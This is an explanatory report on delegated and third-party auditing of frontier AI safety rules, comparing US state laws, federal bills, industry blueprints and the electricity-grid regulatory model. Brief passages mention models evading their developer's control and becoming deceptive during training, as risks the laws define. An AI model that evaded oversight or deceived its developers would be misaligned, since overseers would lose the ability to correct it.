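# Third-party and delegated auditing bodies for frontier AI safety standards

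## What delegated auditing is and where the law stands

In delegated auditing, a government agency is responsible for a safety standard but leaves part of the checking to another organisation, which it supervises. Regulators of electricity grids, aircraft, company accounts, medical devices and factory pollution have all worked this way, with mixed results. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the idea is new in law. In 2023 the discussion was about stricter regulation, and OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The US federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Several states have regulated it anyway, mostly through laws that require developers to publish their safety plans. In 2026 legislators began to consider whether anyone outside the company should check those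 plans, and who should do it.

### The chain from authority to developer

Larkfield, an invented developer, wants to sell access to a new model that can explain enough virology to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. It adds a filter that scans every conversation and blocks requests for such help. It also publishes a safety document promising that the filter will run on all customer traffic and that outside specialists will spend 200 hours trying to defeat it before release. If the law makes those promises binding, someone has to check whether Larkfield keeps them.

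The national authority is the government agency responsible for the standard. It can send its own inspectors to Larkfield or pass the checking to a delegated body, which may be a regional organisation, an industry organisation or a private firm. If it delegates, it must still supervise that body. The delegated body may in turn rely on third-party auditors, which are organisations independent of both Larkfield and its customers. Larkfield supplies the evidence, and the auditors read the logs, interview the engineers and write a report.

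Real schemes often leave out a layer of delegation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, the Commerce Department would license some private auditors directly, so the delegated body and the auditor would be the same organisation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further. The developer picks its own auditor, and the state agency in charge has no power to license, discipline or dismiss one. Strictly speaking, this is compulsory auditing with hardly any delegation, because nobody in government supervises the auditor. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets a stricter condition for a federal scheme, requiring the government to approve any private assurers and keep the authority to act when they fail.

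Two existing offices matter for the top of the chain. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The FRONTIER Act grew from the June 2026 discussion draft, which placed federal oversight in CAISI. The July bill instead gives rule-making and licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

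### Which developers and which risks

The American texts share most of their vocabulary. The Illinois Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, those whose combined gross revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

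The FRONTIER Act keeps the computing threshold but measures a developer's size by both its revenue and its spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, and a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A well-funded laboratory with few customers, such as one that had $100 million in revenue last year and spent $2 billion on training, would therefore escape the Illinois audit but fall under the federal one.

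Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these texts than in ordinary speech. In Illinois it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
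- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The federal bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and refers to help that is not publicly available, where Illinois refers to "expert-level" help. Both texts exclude information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Because the harm must come from a "single incident", ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each, costing $2 billion in total, would fall outside the definition unless a court treated them as one event.

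The statutes call a safety document like Larkfield's a frontier AI framework. It contains the documented technical and organisational protocols that a developer uses to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. Illinois lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the model's numerical parameters) and the risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The developer must publish a description of its approach to each subject, but it can choose the approach. The federal bill would be stricter, because the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation.

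### What an auditor checks

An evaluation is a test or analysis of a model or a safeguard. The specialists' 200-hour attack on Larkfield's filter is an evaluation, and it measures how often, if ever, they get through. An audit is a structured check of the developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a report. Larkfield's auditor would check whether the attack happened as promised, whether the specialists were outsiders, whether the results reached the people who approved the release, and whether the filter was running for every customer last March. The evaluation may serve as evidence in the audit, but a company can commission excellent evaluations and ignore them. The Illinois Act treats the two separately. The developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a third party must also audit the developer every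 year.

An audit can assess compliance or adequacy. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. In an adequacy assessment, the reviewer judges whether the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough. Larkfield could pass a compliance audit with a weak filter if it had promised nothing stronger.

Illinois requires compliance audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this kind of audit as a check against the developer's own published framework. That is the main part, but the Act also requires the auditor to check compliance with its other framework and disclosure duties and to assess the company's internal controls. The Center worries about vague promises. Several laboratories publish lines such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and an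 auditor cannot find a company in breach of such a line because "may" creates no obligation.

The FRONTIER Act would require an annual compliance audit of every large developer, and continuing adequacy assessments as well for every very large developer. The benchmark for adequacy is that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For Larkfield, the assessor would have to weigh the model's value to medicine against a small chance of an epidemic. This is much harder than reading filter logs, and two competent assessors could well disagree. Starting with compliance would let auditing begin while experts still dispute the safety benchmarks, but the company being audited largely writes the rules it is checked against.

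### How an auditor gains official standing

Officials can recognise an auditor in several ways, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that an auditor is competent for a defined kind of work. Larkfield's auditor might be accredited to test safeguards against biological misuse but not to inspect the security of model weights. A licence is legal permission that a firm must have to do the work. Designation gives a firm an official mark of qualification, which clients may value even where the law lets firms without it compete. Registration puts a firm on a public list, from which a reader may learn little more than the firm's name and address.

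The FRONTIER Act sets different requirements for adequacy assessments and compliance audits. An organisation that carries out adequacy assessments would need a federal licence. The bill calls it an independent verification organisation (IVO), a name that California law also uses. An organisation that carries out the annual compliance audit would need only "demonstrated competence", the same phrase as in Illinois, and nobody in government would test that competence beforehand. The public lists that the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois text provide for are of developers rather than auditors.

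### The instruments as of December 2026

The table separates laws from the pending bill and the voluntary pledge.

| Instrument | Status | Binding on developers? | Who audits | First date that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, signed 6 July 2026 | Yes | A third party that the developer retains | 1 January 2028: framework and audit duties begin |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Laws, signed 9 September 2026 | No duty to undergo an audit | IVOs (SB 813); auditors who enrol with the state (AB 1405) | 1 January 2027: SB 813 takes effect |
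| New York RAISE Act | Law, without its audit clause | Yes, for disclosure and incident reporting | Nobody | 1 January 2027: takes effect |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Only if enacted | A third party for compliance; a licensed IVO for adequacy | One year after enactment: compliance audit duty begins |
| EU AI Act | Regulation in force | Yes | No compulsory outside auditor for general-purpose models; the AI Office can evaluate them | 2 August 2026: enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
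| White House Accord | Pledge, signed 29 September 2026 | No | An external auditor | 29 September 2026: signing |

At the end of 2026, none of the American instruments yet requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Illinois comes closest, with an Act that takes effect in January 2027 and an audit duty that begins a year later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the year in between is meant to let companies build their compliance programmes, and they suggest a trial audit during that time.

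California has instead adopted a voluntary framework, SB 813, which covers the organisations that assess AI safety and the conditions on which the state admits them. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. That is true of its focus on assessors, but Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier. The White House Accord is also voluntary. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the president and six technology companies had signed it.

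### New York's missing audit clause

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's in the RAISE Act, but the clause disappeared during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. The Center favours audits and names no company or meeting, so the claim about influence rests on its word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart to the Illinois audit in either California's or New York's law. The finished RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

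New York kept the core that the three state laws share. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended RAISE Act, California's earlier disclosure law SB 53 and the Illinois Act as versions of one template, with near-identical definitions and structure. Illinois's main addition is the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York and California with parts of the EU AI Act, as regimes that rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

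Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit duty in Illinois too, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill. The groups argued that the duty came too early, with no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern replies that everyone has until 2028 to develop these things, and that a modest compliance audit does not need a settled science of AI safety. This is only partly convincing. A deadline may well create a market for auditors, but the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, and it assigns no agency to write them. NYU Stern suggests that the state agency issue non-binding guidance.

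### The federal bill after the November election

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

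The election changed the bargaining over the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico story that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would widen the duty to report incidents and require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved, and submit to audits of it.

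The change most likely to divide the bill's two sponsors concerns state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. States could therefore have stricter laws, and the bill would lose much of what it offered to people who wanted one rulebook. The sponsors had promised a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state regulation when they presented the bill in July, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and Trahan had praised the "single, clear national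 standard".

Auditing itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Passing a bill looks harder. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so unless it passes in the last weeks of the session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Fifty-six senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and a Republican president can veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for frontier-model legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

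Congress could pass a federal audit law in 2027, though probably not one with the clean pre-emption of the July text. Even if it acted early that year and kept the one-year delay, the duty to comply would not begin before 2028. For now, the only fixed audit date for American developers is the one in Illinois.

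## Deciding whether to delegate, and to whom

Illinois lets the developer choose its own auditor. A government that wants more control can use its own inspectors, private auditors that it licenses, a self-regulatory organisation funded by the industry, the regulators that already oversee hospitals or banks, or state or regional governments. Most of the American proposals of 2026 combine several of these, so the arguments are mainly about which body should do what.

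### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that private bodies should do most of the auditing, largely because the alternatives fall short. Publishing safety documents is not enough, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Self-assessment by companies has a poor record in other industries. Government agencies may lack the expertise, staff and agility to do all the auditing themselves. The paper therefore proposes a profession of outside auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, who would read confidential material and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. Such access has precedents, since companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under strict terms.

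These auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At Larkfield, they would check the filter, who can copy the model's weights, and what the company's researchers did with the model before the filter existed.

Public oversight of developers would be indirect under this plan. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers. They know the work well, but their organisations would also gain from a rule that made companies buy such testing.

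The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act stress speed. In June the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office on the bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act draft, called independent verification organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", on the grounds that private organisations can draw on the same innovative capacities and technologies as the laboratories. This is plausible for testing. A private firm can hire an engineer one month and rewrite its tests the next, while an agency is still recruiting. But "inherently" is too strong, because under the July bill an Under Secretary sets the minimum requirements for safety frameworks by regulation, and a verifier cannot update those. The same agility also lets a verifier quickly drop a test that is unpopular.

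The sponsors did not treat private verification as a way to save public money either. Their June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, whose appropriation was then $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

### Clearances and capacity

According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, argued on 17 November 2026 that outside testers are useful to developers but cannot take the government's place. He said they have too little capacity and lack the necessary clearances. At Larkfield, outside virologists could measure how much the model helps a novice. But whether that help would complete a real group's plans may depend on what intelligence agencies know about the group, and they will not tell a tester who has no clearance. OpenAI, which would be subject to any such review, accepts much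 of this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against weapons of mass destruction and secure computing among the things that no private company can replicate.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the review to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and other officials. The developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying it after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.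 The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer introduced the bill on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It is pending before two House committees and, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire with this Congress. The bill would go well beyond current federal policy, which President Trump set out in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to ML Strategies, the order tells agencies to build a voluntary framework for the secure deployment of frontier models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before they share a model with other trusted partners, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. Gottheimer welcomed the order the day it was issued as a step in the right direction, but complained that its "purely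 voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

His argument about secrets is strong, although governments routinely clear private contractors, so a determined agency could close the clearance gap, at least for a few auditors. His argument about capacity is weaker because the government has the same problem. If the NSA has too few people to finish in 60 days, its mandatory review becomes a 60-day wait. The review required by the bill also serves a different purpose from a compliance audit. It might reveal that Larkfield's model has too much virology knowledge, but it wouldn't show whether the filter was still running ten months later.

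Direct inspection had supporters in the U.S. Congress before Gottheimer. A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power. The most detailed recent defence of direct inspection comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, takes the opposite view of government competence from Brundage and colleagues. ARI thinks the government can and must keep deep expertise of its own, but probably cannot keep up with the volume of work as developers, models and kinds of risk multiply.

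Both sides are partly guessing. CAISI already works with three of the leading laboratories on a small budget, which is some evidence for ARI's position, but nobody has tried year-round inspection. Government control also needs published rules to be accountable. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria. If so, elected officials are in charge, but neither developers nor voters can tell what standard they apply.

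### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield would delegate more than checking. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), written when Clark was at OpenAI, applies the idea to attacks on the AI in commercial drones. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) extends it to frontier models. Clark is now at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

They start from two shortages. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn goals into technical requirements at the speed of AI development. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but they end up making choices about fairness and acceptable risk that belong to people whom voters can remove. So Hadfield and Clark would have government choose the goals and private regulators invent the methods. Their example is the danger that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and for Larkfield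 it would go like this:

1. The government states an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Here it is high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get the model to help non-state groups produce dangerous toxins.
2. It announces when it expects to license private red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one.
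3. Companies apply for the licence. A panel of experts judges whether each applicant's methods would achieve the outcome, and decides what counts as "high confidence".
4. Larkfield compares the licensed companies and hires one. That company writes its own requirements, runs its own tests and, if the government has authorised it, can collect fines.
5. If another licensed company offers the same assurance for less money or trouble, Larkfield can switch.
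6. The government keeps auditing the private regulators, and suspends, restricts or revokes the licence of any that falls short.

The private regulator in this scheme does more than an auditor because it also writes the rules that connect the broad goal to the actual tests. Proponents hope that profit will draw money and engineers into developing testing methods, which public agencies are bad at inventing. The model could also spare developers some duplicated work across countries. If Canada and Japan licensed the same private regulator, a developer could enter both markets through one firm, even if the two governments set different goals.

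The obvious objection is that developers will pick the most lenient verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this against all these proposals, since developers typically choose and pay their verifiers. It suggests compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that missed the government's goals would lose its licence.

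That reply works when the government can measure the goal. Self-driving cars crash often enough for an agency to compare one regulator's clients with another's. But a year without a biological attack looks the same whether Larkfield's regulator was strict or lax. The expert panel would have to judge the methods directly, which would take much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators may collude with their clients to cheat on public goals, and they cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the oversight of Boeing as failures to supervise an intermediary. They also accept that governments will need more experts and robust funding either way.

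The small number of frontier developers is also a problem for this model. Part of its appeal is that a government could supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and supervising five regulators instead of eight developers saves almost no work. If eight developers split their business evenly among five regulators, each regulator would have fewer than two clients on average. Losing one could cost a regulator more than half its income, which would make it reluctant to fail a client. Regulators with plenty of work outside frontier AI would be less exposed, and Hadfield and Clark recognise that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market.

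Supporters expect competition to have the opposite effect. Fathom's *A Market for AI Regulation?* presents a podcast in which Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such schemes, argue for this view.

Hadfield and Freedman discuss how such a market could start a "race to the top" in safety standards. That requires developers to gain something from choosing a strict regulator, such as customers who care or a legal benefit that only a credible certificate brings. The early version of California's SB 813 offered liability protection for compliance, which gives companies a reason to want the certificate but not a hard test. *Both eyes open* (2023), a modelling paper, defends such markets more cautiously. It models private regulators and AI companies under a single government and argues that "vigilant incentives" from that government help these markets improve safety,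 so much still depends on how the state treats the regulators. The market approach looks best suited to harms that, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to count.

Fathom's proposed independent oversight marketplace gives government a larger role than the word "market" suggests, since government would authorise the verifiers. Certification would be voluntary for companies, but Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* accepts that only government can set a baseline that applies to everyone, because voluntary standards bind only those who opt in.

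### A self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation would replace the competing verifiers with one body, funded by the developers and overseen by an agency. It would have legal power to set or enforce rules for all developers. Its staff could know the technology well, and no developer could choose a more lenient examiner because there would be only one.

None of the FRONTIER Act, the OpenAI blueprint and the ARI blueprint proposes a self-regulatory body for developers. The closest proposal is the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want, but it would discipline auditors rather than developers, and whether it counted as self-regulation would depend on who paid for it and chose its board. ARI rejects self-regulation outright. To prevent private verifiers from becoming a "self-regulating guild", it would give them no power to make rules and no governing body of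 their own.

A standards organisation made up of frontier developers could be captured by its members. Hadfield and Clark cite research finding that industry groups supplied, on average, 60 to 65 percent of the responses to proposed American accounting rules. Those rules affect thousands of companies with different interests. Because there are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, two or three could dominate the organisation, and they might all prefer the same weak rule. Electricity grid regulation, in which an industry-rooted organisation works with regional enforcers under a federal agency, is a better model for such an organisation than anything yet proposed for AI.

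### Hospitals, banks and the grid

Suppose a hospital uses Larkfield's model to summarise patient records, a bank uses it to screen loan applications and a grid operator uses it to schedule repairs. Medical, banking and electricity regulators already have inspectors and legal powers there. They would probably recognise a dangerous dose, an unlawful loan refusal or a botched repair sooner than a frontier AI auditor would, and they would know how serious it was. Hadfield and Clark think medical device regulators see first-hand how AI upsets the usual methods of testing.

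People who want to regulate AI by its uses favour oversight at this level. Their strongest argument, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that it leaves developers free to experiment without licences and extensive technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it does, because rules on users can discourage adoption and so burden developers indirectly.

A larger problem is that much of the danger arises before there is any use to inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if a model becomes deceptive or acquires some other dangerous property, it will do so during training, before a hospital has bought anything. They also point to risks that have little to do with a product, such as an insider sabotaging the developer's safety systems. ARI adds that models in internal use can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. A banking regulator has no reason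 to visit Larkfield's training cluster, and no sector regulator covers someone who asks the model about pathogens from a laptop at home.

Sectoral regulators are therefore poorly suited to checking frontier developers on their own, but they could give a national authority incident reports and specialists. OpenAI wants national-security and scientific agencies to lend CAISI staff and data immediately, and ARI would allow the Commerce Department to lead with help from other departments.

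### States

One practical argument for giving the work to states is that Illinois made audits compulsory while Congress was still debating. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the same model.

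A state that enforces its own law is not a delegate, however. The June draft of the federal bill came closer to delegation. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the non-public information from audits and verification, and would have shared the power to enforce the federal standard with the US Attorney General. Trahan's office argued that having several enforcers of one standard would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". This is probably the best use of states, since it adds people who can sue a developer without adding rules the developer must follow.

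Separate state standards are harder to defend for this risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that two states with the same computing threshold could count computation differently, for instance by including or excluding failed training runs, and so disagree about whether the law covers a model. States also have little access to federal intelligence and would compete with each other and the federal government for the same few specialists.

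On the six criteria that matter most, the options compare roughly as follows.

| Checker | Expertise | Speed | Classified information | Cost | Independence | Democratic accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Strong on weapons; short of AI engineers | Slow to hire and make rules | Best access | Taxpayers pay | Strong against developers, weaker against political pressure | Direct, if the rules are public |
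| Licensed private auditors | Close to the technology, but few firms yet | Fast at changing tests | Only with clearances | Developers pay; taxpayers fund supervision | Weak where the developer chooses and pays | Indirect, through the licence |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Deep industry knowledge | Fast when members agree | Only with clearances | Members pay | Weak, because members fund it | Weak unless an agency approves its rules |
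| Sectoral regulators | Strong on uses, weak on training | Powers and staff already exist | Varies by agency | Taxpayers pay, in every sector | Varies by sector | Direct |
| States or regions | Uneven | Quick to legislate | Little | Duplicated between states | Free of Washington, open to local lobbying | Direct, but only to their own voters |

### Two blueprints for dividing the work

OpenAI and ARI both combine public and private checkers, and they agree more than one might expect about who should certify the private ones. They disagree about who judges whether safeguards are good enough and who can stop a release.

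| Function | OpenAI, June 2026 | ARI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting minimum standards | Congress, building on the state laws; CAISI develops technical standards | The government, which may not reduce the margin of safety |
| Testing models before release | CAISI, once it has the capacity | Government teams |
| Auditing compliance | A third party that the developer retains each year | The government first; accredited private verifiers may join later |
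| Judging safeguards | CAISI before release; CAISI-certified assessors periodically | The government, always |
| Approving private assessors | CAISI | The government, for each kind of risk |
| Stopping a release | The developer decides | The government for 72 hours, then a court |
| State laws on frontier safety | Congress overrides them | States may go beyond the federal minimum |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend fixes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time. Between releases, private assessors would examine internal deployments, security and progress toward recursive self-improvement, and report to CAISI. OpenAI proposes reaching a federal law through what it calls "reverse federalism",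 in which states try out the rules, Congress adopts them for the whole country, and the federal law then replaces the state versions. The plan would give government far more information than it has now, but would leave the final decision on release with OpenAI and its competitors, which serves OpenAI's interests.

ARI would begin with government examiners alone because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists. One team would test the models, and another would supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. If a designated official later certifies that enough competent verifiers exist for one kind of risk, such as biological weapons, each developer would face two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by a private verifier the developer chooses. In a third phase, the government would replace its own examination with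 one by a second private verifier that it assigns, though it would still carry out a share of all examinations itself. ARI would delegate only compliance work, never the question of adequacy, which it treats as public policy because the answer shapes the next set of standards.

The FRONTIER Act sits between ARI's position and OpenAI's plan. It gives adequacy assessments to licensed private organisations, which ARI would not do. According to BillTrack50, it also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency, a power that OpenAI's plan does not provide for. ARI summarises its view of the bill in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

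ARI has the better division of labour. A competent private firm can check from the logs whether Larkfield ran its filter. But whether the filter is enough depends on secret intelligence and on how much risk the public should bear, and a company that Larkfield pays is badly placed to make that judgment. The drawback is that ARI's first phase has no private verifiers, so it needs Congress to be willing to fund a large corps of examiners from the start.

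## Delegating to regional bodies: the electricity grid model

In 2005 Congress made reliability standards for the electricity grid compulsory and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had until then mainly regulated energy markets, in charge of them. The law required FERC to certify and supervise one organisation that would write and enforce the standards. In 2006 FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which electric utilities had founded in 1968. NERC delegates most of the compliance checking to six regional entities, each of which polices the power companies in its part of the country.

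FERC is the national authority in this chain, and NERC is a self-regulatory organisation. Copying the arrangement for AI would mean letting an industry body write the standards and regional bodies enforce them, but policymakers could adopt either feature without the other. Regional enforcement has a better record than industry rule-writing.

### How the standards became compulsory

For its first decades, NERC relied only on peer pressure. A company that ran its lines carelessly could black out its neighbours, who therefore had reason to complain. By the late 1990s, as competition entered the industry, a NERC panel and a Department of Energy task force had both concluded that peer pressure was no longer enough. As First and Faugust (2025) recount in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, NERC then led the drafting of legislation that would give it legal powers. It borrowed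 the design from securities regulation, where industry bodies discipline brokers under a federal agency. Several bills included NERC's text, but none passed.

In August 2003 a blackout left more than 50 million people without power in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to it. Two years later Congress adopted NERC's text almost word for word.

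### Writing and approving a standard

Overgrown trees touching power lines were among the causes of the 2003 blackout. Operators also lacked the alarms to see what was happening and the training to react in time. A compulsory standard now requires owners of transmission lines to manage the vegetation on and beside the land that the lines cross.

A standard like this starts with a drafting team at NERC. Companies and other interested parties comment on the draft and vote on it, NERC's board approves it, and NERC files it with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's expertise on technical content, but must not defer to NERC on the standard's effect on competition. If FERC disapproves the standard, it must remand it (send it back) to NERC. FERC can also order NERC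 to write a standard on a particular problem and set a deadline, but it cannot dictate the wording. FERC often orders standards this way. Its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), for example, covers standards that FERC had told NERC to write.

The process can be slow because the companies that must obey a standard also vote on it. In 2024, NERC still lacked agreement on a standard for wind and solar plants as FERC's deadline approached. It called a technical conference, revised the draft and got it through a final ballot. Under a rule that FERC approved in November 2023, NERC's board can, in extraordinary circumstances, order a standard that the companies' process has failed to produce.

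### From violation to penalty

Suppose the owner of a transmission line lets the trees grow too close. The case would normally go through these stages:

1. **Registration.** NERC's public registry shows which companies must comply and in what role, here as a transmission owner. If a company does not come forward, its regional entity writes to say that it intends to register it. The company can appeal within NERC and then to FERC. NERC and the regional entities have dealt with about 35 such appeals since 2007.
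2. **Monitoring.** The regional entity audits the company, makes spot checks and receives the company's own reports of violations.
3. **Finding.** The regional entity establishes what happened and for how long, and checks that the company has fixed it. Almost every case ends in a settlement.
4. **Penalty.** The amount must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to put things right quickly.
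5. **NERC's review.** NERC can review the regional entity's decision. It then files a notice of penalty with FERC, setting out the facts and the record.
6. **FERC's review.** The company can ask for a review within 30 days, or FERC can start one itself. Otherwise the penalty takes effect.
7. **Appeal.** A federal appeals court can review FERC's orders. The aluminium producer Alcoa took FERC's orders certifying NERC to court and lost in 2009.

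The legal maximum penalty was $1,584,648 per violation per day in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. NERC's own guidelines, last updated in 2021, list a maximum of $1,291,894. Most penalties are far below both figures. In 2009 NERC filed 564 penalties for older and mostly minor violations in a single batch. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars, and the other 23 totaled $91,000.

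Enforcement cases can last for years. The worst tree-related outage under the compulsory standards cut power to about 40,000 customers in 2007, although the failure spread no further than one neighbouring system. FERC ruled on the case in 2011 and issued a further order on rehearing in 2012, five years after the outage. Such long cases are unusual, because companies rarely contest penalties and FERC rarely reopens them. First and Faugust found only one case in which FERC had examined all the evidence afresh, and FERC upheld the $52,000 penalty in 2015. Ordinary cases still take time, with violations in the caseload averaging 11.2 months old in 2013.

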